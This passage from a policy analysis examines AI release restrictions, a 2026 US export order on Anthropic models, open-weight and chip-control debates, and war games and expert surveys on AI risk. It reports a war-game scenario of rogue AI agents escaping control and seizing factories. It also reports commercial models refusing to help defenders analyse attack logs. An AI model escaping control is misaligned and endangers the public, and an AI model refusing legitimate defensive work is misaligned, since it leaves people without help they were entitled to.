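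The Stimson Center is more persuasive about control. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but worries that a less scrupulous company could use the same reasoning to decide who gets good answers from AI. Anthropic can reply that it widened access at almost every step it controlled. It expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, released a public version a week later, and gave other security professionals a way to get access in October. A company trying to preserve a monopoly for its partners would probably not have done this. But Anthropic set the conditions at every stage and could change them again.

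### Security or political leverage

With one letter, the export order removed a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Ten days earlier, Trump had declined in an executive order to authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, but export law gave officials a similar power. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

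Much of the harm fell on foreign defenders. The partial approval of 26 June covered only American organisations, and when the order ended, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5. While they lacked access, part of the risk of cyberattack may have moved from Americans to people abroad, which would be a risk transfer. The Stimson Center adds that other countries now know Washington can cut off American AI without warning, and may turn to Chinese models.

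It also raises the possibility that the order was meant to discipline Anthropic, which had recently clashed in public with the administration over the military's use of Claude. Several facts fit this suspicion. The letter did not explain the concern, the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic said competitors' models could do the same things. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

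Other facts fit the government's stated reason, national security, at least as well. The report that alarmed officials was real and came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic's published commitments cover testing and security, not military use. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. Anthropic itself called the order a misunderstanding.

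A remark by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has also made the decision look more political than it may have been. Fortune (2026) summarised him as saying the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean a test of loyalty. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes him at greater length. There he refers to "alignment across the US Government", which sounds more like getting several agencies to agree. But he also says that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which is the language of a licence, even though the executive order had stated that it was not creating one.

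A hurried reaction to an alarming report explains the known facts without a plan to punish the company, so the evidence for deliberate leverage is weak. The order may have given the government leverage anyway. A company that lost its main product on a Friday evening has a reason to avoid offending officials in later disputes, even if nobody threatens it. The arrangements that followed, under which the government now sees Anthropic's strongest models before the public does, will outlast the order.

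This access could also make people safer from Anthropic. Outside testers with a right to examine a model can find problems that its developer missed or would prefer to hide, and they reduce the developer's control over it. The government's new role could be mainly a check or mainly a source of arbitrary power, depending on the procedure for using it. In June there was no defined process of the kind that Amodei proposed in November, and no agreed standard for how serious a weakness had to be before the government stepped in.

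### What to compare the restrictions with

Whether the April restriction was a good choice depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it had released Mythos Preview to everyone, control over access would have been less concentrated, but criminals could immediately have used the model to write attacks. If it had kept the model to itself, no outside defender would have benefited, and Anthropic would have held more power than it did under Project Glasswing. Waiting until June and starting with Fable would have avoided favouring some organisations for nine weeks, but the partners would have started their repairs later.

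The episode shows that a developer can restrict a model and then widen access within months, that repairs can fall far behind discoveries, and that the US government can take a leading AI model off the market in an evening. As a single case, it can't establish how often gated releases concentrate power, or whether this one lowered total risk. OpenAI's programme doesn't provide a useful comparison, because it took much the same approach at the same time.

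Researchers may still be able to get better evidence, because Anthropic admitted organisations in batches. If the partners published how quickly they repaired serious flaws before and after joining, researchers could compare the April group with the June group, much as Cohen and Einav compared American states that passed seat belt laws at different times. The groups differed, since the first was mostly technology companies and the second included hospitals and utilities. But both faced the same surge in AI-discovered flaws, so the comparison could help separate the effect of having Mythos from the effect of a general rise in attention to security.

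## Limits on open-weight models and AI chips

Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening and bring it back less than three weeks later because it had never given customers the model's weights. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently. Critics of open release worry about misuse, and defenders worry that without it a few companies will control AI. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, so the debate over open release has merged with the debate over whether the United States should deny Chinese developers the chips they need for training.

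### What happens when a developer publishes the weights

A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and repair a safeguard after someone gets past it. A company can do none of this to an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Anyone with suitable hardware can train such a model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* contrasts these models with open-source software, which usually becomes safer when outsiders can inspect it. Users of that software can install a repaired version, but a criminal who has removed a model's safeguards won't install a version that restores them.

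The same loss of control protects customers from their supplier. Any company with servers can host an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes how competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, so a business running one in June could have kept using it when the export order cut off Fable.

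Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. These models refused because the material looked dangerous, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), so Hugging Face used open models on its own computers instead. This is one case, and a programme for vetted defenders might have solved the problem, but a company under attack can't always wait for approval.

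Whether open models help defenders more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. In software, both sides can use a model to search for the same flaws, and the defender can repair them. Defenders may be at a disadvantage in biology. Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. Because these arguments concern particular abilities, they support testing a model for those abilities before release more than a rule about all open-weight models.

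### How a ban, a licence and a hosting rule would divide the costs

If the US government banned American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, the ban would mostly hurt companies that build products on other developers' models. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* gives the example of Anysphere, a San Francisco start-up that acknowledged basing its latest product on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anysphere's coding tool, Cursor, competes with products from OpenAI and Anthropic. A large developer with its own model would lose nothing from a ban and might gain customers.

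A ban on Chinese AI models would do little against misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that companies can keep a downloaded model on their own machines, which makes a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Law-abiding businesses would mostly obey it anyway, but Amodei objects that they are unlikely to launch a cyberattack.

Even a licence requirement could prevent developers from releasing models openly. An essay in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, argues that export licences would force developers to check who their customers are, which would end open access. A closed developer could add these checks to its existing system of accounts and payment records, but an open developer would have to become a closed one.

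Exempting published models creates the opposite problem. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of certain closed models, but not the weights of models that anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this gap. Under such a rule, a developer could avoid the licence by publishing its weights, which nobody can reverse. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

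Licensing also gives officials discretion over who may compete. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether American courts would treat weights as protected speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. These protections usually include clear criteria, prompt decisions and a right to go to court. They would matter most to small developers, which are less able than Google to wait out a long review or win over officials in private.

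A hosting rule would apply to companies that run open models for others. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Suppose a host faces a 1% chance each year of a $100 million claim, which averages $1 million a year. That is 2% of annual revenue for a specialist host that takes in $50 million, and an actual claim would bankrupt it. A cloud company with annual revenue of $100 billion would face more claims because it has more customers, but it could survive any one of them.

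The hosting rule might also make misuse harder to detect. Hosts can see unusual activity on their servers. If liability drove them out of the market, some of their customers would move to closed models and others would run the open models privately, where no outside company could notice a problem.

### The American debate since July 2026

The argument became urgent on 16 July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model released up to then. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes it as scoring near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models. Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, and that a ban could lock in the dominance of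 OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials had previously considered putting Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to deal with.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions over distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's best model, Fable, in this way. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, heard from several people who didn't see how Moonshot could have done so in the time available. Fable had been public for a total of only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so Moonshot probably didn't build the whole model from Fable's answers, though it could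 have used them late in training.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) is a letter against restrictions, published on 24 July by 25 companies and other organisations. It argues that open weights prevent the gains from AI from being "concentrated in a few hands" and mean that customers don't have to depend on one supplier. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace, but it also describes a small number of closed models as single points of failure.

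The signatories had commercial reasons to agree. None of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), and every model developer among them already published weights. Nvidia has an especially strong interest because Google and Amazon run much of their AI on chips they design themselves, while a company that installs an open model on its own servers usually has to buy chips from someone else. Microsoft and Dell sell the cloud services and servers that customers use to run open models, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in start-ups that want cheap open models.

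Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they mostly sell closed models. According to Webull, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company had "long benefited from open source". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a "strong and secure open ecosystem" and for responsible standards covering both open and closed systems. Google also publishes a family of small open models called Gemma, so it has an interest in both open and closed models.

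OpenAI's position was less definite. Just before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models and manage their risks. OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work. Signing the letter committed OpenAI to little, because its signatories asked governments to avoid "premature restrictions" without saying when a restriction stops being premature.

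Anthropic didn't sign, even after Amazon, its largest investor, did. Amodei wrote in the company's statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called harmless ones "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Masnick replied that these measures would ban everything that makes open models good.

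That is an exaggeration, because a developer with enough chips could still publish a model that passed the tests. But the first two measures would mainly hinder the Chinese labs that release most of the leading open models, so Anthropic could oppose a ban and still end up with fewer open competitors. The effect of the third measure depends on the standard. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, but not an open model capable enough to rival Claude.

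### What was in force by December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General US ban on open-weight models | None |
| US limits on the use of Chinese models | Considered in 2025 and again in 2026 |
| Federal framework for examining models before release | In operation, and unpublished as of October |
| Mandatory tests for all highly capable models | Proposal |
| Antitrust protection in return for open releases | Proposal |
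| Chinese export controls on AI technologies | Draft of 16 October |
| US licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | In force since 19 November |

Axios reported in August that the federal framework explicitly leaves open models alone after their release, while officials were negotiating separately over limits on Chinese models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that the public doesn't know which models it covers. This secrecy makes it hard for a small developer to find out whether it needs to take part. The framework also has little influence over Chinese developers, who don't need to stay on good terms with Washington.

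The law can do more before a model is published than after. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The government could stop foreigners from using Fable by writing to one company, but once people have copied a model, no single company can cut off access to it. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) took up two questions that were still open: what a ban would look like and whether any government could carry it out.

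The Manhattan Institute's proposal is meant to avoid the tradeoff. American AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, companies that used the exemption would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and hard to plan around.

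The plan could reduce dependence on both Chinese developers and a few closed suppliers. It would also let the largest American companies cooperate more closely, so an antitrust authority would have to make sure they discussed security and not prices. The evaluations matter even more than they do for closed models, where an evaluator who misses a dangerous ability can correct the mistake later. A fixed schedule would add pressure to pass a model on time, so the plan would be safer if a failed evaluation cancelled the release but the company kept its exemption.

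### How much open models restrain the largest companies

Open-weight models are close enough to the best closed models to compete for much ordinary work. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability. Kimi K3, an open model, did even better on some commercial tasks. *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* (Govrin) reports that it ranked above Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web pages and beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a set of coding and agent tests at roughly 40% lower cost. At that difference, a start-up that spent $600,000 a year on Kimi K3 would pay about $1 million for the same work with the closed models.

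Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking, where a joint British and American evaluation found it significantly below other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In July, the best-known open model therefore competed well commercially but less well at hacking, which made the tradeoff milder than either side's arguments implied. With a lag of four to seven months, the tradeoff would not stay mild for long.

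The most useful figure on open models' market share comes from Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, who said in January that they produced a quarter of all tokens, the word fragments used to measure AI output. If every open token cost 40% less than a closed one, open models would account for about 17% of spending. Huang had an interest in giving a high number, and the count includes simple tasks for which nobody would buy a frontier model.

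Even so, the figure suggests that if every open model disappeared, closed suppliers' volume would rise by at most roughly a third, and by less if some users gave up rather than switched. But token counts don't measure the whole effect, because cheap open models also limit what suppliers can charge customers who stay with closed models. To measure that, researchers would need to compare how closed models' prices changed after a strong open release with how prices changed for tasks the open model did badly.

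Open competition hasn't stopped the leaders from growing. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as heading for a stock market flotation that might value it at a trillion dollars. Open models therefore seem to limit prices and any supplier's power to refuse service, but do little to limit the size of the largest developers. They can also shift market power to chipmakers, who get more of the profit if models become cheap and interchangeable. Nvidia's dominance in chips is also a form of concentration.

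Chinese labs lead in developing open models. All four models on Hedlin's list of the most capable open models are Chinese: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Nvidia's open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index in June, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor.

Western companies have since released more open-weight models. Mistral, a French developer, published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

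### Who would gain from an American limit

The answer depends on what the limit covers and on what China does.

| Limit | Likely effect in the US | Likely effect elsewhere | Effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on using Chinese models | American developers gain, open and closed | Chinese labs keep their customers | Very small |
| US ban on American open releases | Closed American developers and Chinese labs both gain | Chinese labs gain | Small while the best open models are Chinese |
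| Chinese ban on open releases | American developers gain, open and closed | Western open developers gain | Slower access to new abilities |
| Both governments end open releases | Closed American developers gain most | Customers depend on American or Chinese suppliers | The largest delay |

An attacker will use the best open model available, so withdrawing the second-best achieves little. While Chinese labs lead in open models, a limit on American releases alone would sacrifice some competition and barely reduce misuse. Masnick thinks it would also guarantee that the world's open software was built around foreign models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further and calls limits on domestic open models potentially the greatest single threat to American leadership in AI. That is hard to reconcile with the most capable American models being closed,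 but it is more plausible if leadership means that other people build on American models.

Dependence on Chinese open models has its own risks. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares them to Huawei's telephone networks. The developer gives away the weights but sells the services around them, so customers come to depend on it. They depend on it less than they would on a closed supplier, because they keep a working model if the relationship ends, but that model becomes outdated over time. The Manhattan Institute also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier to manipulate than American ones.

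China may restrict its own releases. In a July speech, Xi Jinping both praised openness and called for security and control. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers putting models with restricted technology on computers abroad, but not selling access to models over the internet. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from openness.

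If China adopts the draft and applies it to published weights, its labs could still sell foreigners access to models running on the labs' own computers. Chinese suppliers, and through them the Chinese government, could then cut customers off, as the US government did in June. Attackers would have to wait longer for new abilities. An American limit on open releases would also do much more than it would now to prevent misuse and to concentrate power, because American and European companies would be the main remaining source of strong open models.

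### Chip controls as a response to a rival

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret for the army. He therefore wants to restrict AI chips. The restrictions are meant to reduce the risk that a rival misuses AI, but they could also make the race faster or less careful and strengthen the position of American incumbents.

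The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in other countries. The Commerce Department released a rule against this on 16 November (see CNAS, *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*). Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

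It is too early to tell whether the rule slows Chinese labs, but a hypothetical case shows what a delay would do. Suppose Moonshot releases a major model every six months, and each is five months behind the frontier when it appears. Its newest model is then between five and eleven months behind, or eight on average. If losing access to foreign chips stretched the wait between releases to twelve months, the average would rise to eleven. Attackers who relied on Moonshot's models would wait about three months longer for new abilities, but so would the businesses that use them to avoid paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Releases from Alibaba or DeepSeek might fill part of the gap.

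Chip controls can indirectly limit open-weight models, probably more effectively than a ban on using them, because the controls slow the development of models that criminals could download. Amodei mentions this as a secondary benefit. The same slowdown also reduces competition.

### What the controls have done so far

There is good evidence that China is short of chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites 2026 estimates of about 6.89 million chips for the American side and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, measured in Nvidia B300 equivalents. He adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. They know their own businesses, and admitting a weakness does not help them win customers.

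The controls give Huawei a protected market, and some people also expected them to defeat their own purpose by leading China to make its own chips. But on these estimates, Huawei's output is only 1% to 2% of the American side's. If Huawei doubled production every year, it would take five to seven years to reach the American side's 2026 level. A policy meant to buy time before AI becomes much more powerful could succeed even if it eventually created a strong competitor.

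It is harder to judge whether the chip limits made Chinese labs more efficient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese labs are adapting to the limits rather than being held back by them, and gives DeepSeek as an example. Tech Jack Solutions' *The Export Control Paradox* reports a similar warning from a US congressional advisory commission that the restrictions drove Chinese labs to find more efficient methods. Chinese labs did produce strong models with fewer chips, but the controls didn't necessarily cause those discoveries, because every AI company saves money by using fewer chips, including American companies that have plenty.

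Kimi K3 shows that the controls as they stood did not prevent a Chinese lab from getting within months of the frontier. It doesn't show that controls fail in general, since Chinese labs could still rent foreign chips, buy smuggled ones and learn from American models through distillation. A Just Security essay on technological competition with China reasonably concludes that controls impose costs and delays but can no longer decide who leads. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strict controls, also says their purpose is to "delay and degrade" Chinese AI, and adds that they give the US time to deploy its own models first.

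The November rule may allow a better test. Some Chinese labs rely heavily on data centres abroad, and others mostly use chips they already own. If the first group's releases slow over the next year and the second group's don't, the rule is probably the reason. The US government is also trying to stop distillation, and researchers would have to account for this effort because it could slow both groups.

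### Whether the controls make the race more dangerous

In the mathematical models of racing, a longer lead lets the front-runner take more care, while greater hostility between rivals makes it take less. Chip controls could increase both the lead and the hostility, so they could make AI development safer or more dangerous. A longer lead improves safety only if the leader spends the extra time on it. FDD wants to use that time to speed up American deployment, which would leave little of it for testing.

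A Lawfare essay rejects two assumptions behind American policy: that the country can stay ahead by denying its best AI to rivals, and that it can't risk regulating AI at home because China won't. Together, these assumptions would make responding to a rival a reason for weaker safety rules, whatever the rival did. The United States has not fully followed the second, since in 2026 the government began examining models before their release.

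Some events since July look like escalation. Washington threatened sanctions, Beijing drafted its own export controls, and Washington then closed the remote-access loophole. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official explanation that the draft is routine and not aimed at any country. Governments often say this about measures that do target a country, but the draft covers 40 technologies, including biomedicine and solar power, which makes simple retaliation less likely. The rivalry also hasn't prevented talks. Xi visited the White House in September, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI afterwards.

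A shortage of chips might lead a lab to skip safety tests, which use computing power that it could spend on training. It might also lead the lab to build less capable models, which are less dangerous. Showing that chip controls raised the risk of accidents or misalignment would require evidence that the controls led Chinese labs to spend less time testing their models. Estimates of chip production and the gaps between releases don't provide that evidence.

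Amodei wants to keep chips from China and also thinks safety testing has to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He hopes that a shared interest in preventing biological attacks will be enough to secure its cooperation. Chip controls could make that cooperation harder by convincing Beijing that safety is a pretext for holding China back, or easier by giving Washington something to offer in return for inspections. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws on the West's Cold War export controls, asks whether advocates have overestimated how much power China's dependence on foreign chips gives the United States. If they have, the controls are less effective at holding China back and also give Washington less to bargain with.

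## War games and expert surveys

No government has had to respond to a devastating AI attack by a rival, so nobody has seen whether such an attack would lead to rushed AI development or tighter central control. Researchers have instead run war games in which officials and analysts recommend responses to a hypothetical crisis. They have also surveyed experts on how likely various AI catastrophes are, with and without efforts to prevent them.

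### A cyberattack that nobody could trace

RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players usually act as the president's senior national security advisers. The version closest to a rival's attack is Robot Insurgency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, as described in *Infinite Potential* (2025). In the first half, players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, a briefer told players that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, and that these agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

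The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

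This is the clearest risk tradeoff in any of these games. If a government prepares for war with China when the real culprit is an escaped AI, its response to suspected misuse makes a misalignment disaster harder to contain. The opposite mistake would also be harmful, because the government would be cooperating with its attacker. If the president's advisers think that wrongly confronting China would do three times as much harm as wrongly cooperating with it, they should confront China only when they are more than 75% sure that it is to blame. But the players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, so they might not wait for that much evidence.

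The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These are good candidates for risk-superior measures. Players in all four sessions also wanted to be able to shut down dangerous machines selectively, which might require switches built into the products. Such switches could stop a hijacked car, but a government could also use them against its opponents. In two sessions, players discussed the implications for security and civil rights.

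In every session, at least some players wanted a plan for rapidly developing and deploying defensive AI, which is the closest thing to racing in the results. Such a plan could reduce misuse without much added danger if it meant better tools for finding and repairing flaws, but rushing out more capable general models would be riskier. The published results don't show which the players had in mind.

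### A rival close to AGI

Two Moonshots, a RAND scenario without an attack, tested the fear of falling behind more directly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions. Players first learned that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

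Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This difference fits the mathematical models, in which a race becomes more dangerous the worse each side thinks a rival's victory would be. It doesn't show that fear of China caused anyone to take safety less seriously, since players may have held both opinions before the game.

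Some of the proposals would have increased both racing and centralization. Players often suggested more investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw an opportunity to give AI laboratories sensitive or even classified government data. A company that received all this would develop AI faster and have an advantage that its competitors couldn't buy. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead favoured responses that bypassed the government's usual procedures, which are slow but in some cases keep officials from abusing their power.

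### Defending against a virus and against Red Kraken

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's largest published set of sessions on one scenario, comprising ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally released a virus designed with AI and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority, however, was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help against any outbreak and wouldn't require the government to decide who can use a model.

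Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet ministers in an AI-enabled crisis. European governments are a useful comparison because they depend heavily on American and Chinese models, and officials who fear a cyberattack can't order a foreign developer such as OpenAI to work faster.

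*Red Kraken* describes a game that CSIS, a Washington think tank, held on 21 July 2026 with members of two congressional committees. They defended the United States in a 2027 crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, from ports and railways to the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent did.

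The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it kept attacking the ports but also attacked the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers, carriers and the government. In the last round it attacked undefended AI logistics software, corrupting the information that people used to make decisions. Defending one target had moved part of the danger to another, which could be a risk transfer if different people depended on the second target.

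The rules made this shift likely. Suppose there are ten targets, each side has 20 tokens, and the attacker sees the defence before choosing. If the defender puts two tokens on every target, the attacker needs five tokens to win each one and can win four. If the defender instead puts five tokens on each of the four most important targets, the attacker can win the other six with three tokens each. The defender loses more targets this way but may still have chosen well, because the four it saves matter most. Real defenders can also protect many targets at once, such as by repairing software that all the targets use.

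The game offered no way to race, centralize AI development or negotiate, so it provides no evidence on how often politicians would choose those options. Defense One (2026), reporting on the game, quotes the Republican congressman Michael McCaul as saying that China was only three to five months behind. "That's not very long, in my judgment," he added. That view could become a reason to hurry or a reason to repair ports. The recommendations CSIS drew from the game were mostly aimed at strengthening defences, including better sharing of information about threats and longer-lasting grants for local cyberdefence.

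### What the games can measure

Intelligence Rising, an older game, has players represent at least four governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Researchers studied 43 games over four years, drawing on the experience of the people who had run them. They emphasised that races were destabilising, and found that international agreements kept emerging but players had trouble making them last.

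The racing is unsurprising, because the game focuses on conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI. The game also aims to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may affect what the organisers notice and remember. The agreements are somewhat more informative, because players reached them despite the competition built into the game.

None of these exercises produced a usable rate of racing, centralizing or cooperating:

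| Exercise | Sessions | Racing | Centralization | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Built into the game | No count | Agreements recurred but were fragile |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Some players in every session wanted defensive AI quickly | Players in every session wanted the power to shut down machines | Players in every session wanted to work with China against the rogue AI |
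| Two Moonshots | 6 | Preferred by those who most feared falling behind | Closer ties between government and laboratories | Preferred by those most worried about safety |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | No count | Players debated restricting models | No count |
| Red Kraken | 1 | Not an option | Not an option | Not an option |

The cooperation in Robot Insurgency is the most consistent result, but it came after a briefer had confirmed that a rogue AI was responsible. A real government might wait months for an answer and then not believe it. Nobody played China, so China could not reject an offer or take advantage of one. Smith and colleagues designed the scenario to emphasise loss of control, and they changed it slightly between sessions. Players would probably have been much less keen to cooperate if investigators in the second half had traced the attack to the Chinese army.

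Four sessions are also very few. If only half of all such groups would favour cooperation, all four would still do so about 6% of the time. The sessions had 50 players in total, but players in the same two-hour discussion influence one another, so their opinions aren't independent. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and one group of 12 had just one. The others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere, who may think about AI crises very differently from a defence secretary.

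By October 2025, according to RAND's Girven, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, or about six sessions per scenario, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. The sessions were meant to reveal problems and gaps in planning, and they have done that well. The finding that groups need to identify an attacker before choosing between confrontation and cooperation is valuable even if nobody knows how many groups would choose each.

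To measure the effect of a rival's attack, researchers would have to tell some groups, chosen at random, that China was responsible and tell others that the cause was an accident or a rogue AI. Suppose 40% of groups would recommend faster AI development after an accident and 70% would after an attack by China. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 42 groups of 12 for each version, or roughly 1,000 players. It would be much cheaper to brief players individually and record their recommendations before they talked to each other, because about 84 people, or seven sessions of 12, would then be enough.

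Smith and colleagues have suggested future versions of Robot Insurgency in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure. CSIS wants Congress to test bills against an AI opponent while drafting them. Those tests could cover side effects if other players represented companies that could cut safety testing or lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

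### What 272 experts expected

War games record what people would do in one crisis. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm they expected from 24 kinds of AI risk by September 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

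For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

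With mitigation, expected severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The average estimated chance of catastrophe also fell sharply for the risks most relevant to tradeoffs. Each share in this table is one risk's portion of the sum of the five.

| Risk | Chance under business as usual | Chance with mitigation | Proportional fall | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
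| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% | 23% | 24% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% | 22% | 24% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% | 19% | 22% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% | 18% | 18% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% | 18% | 14% |

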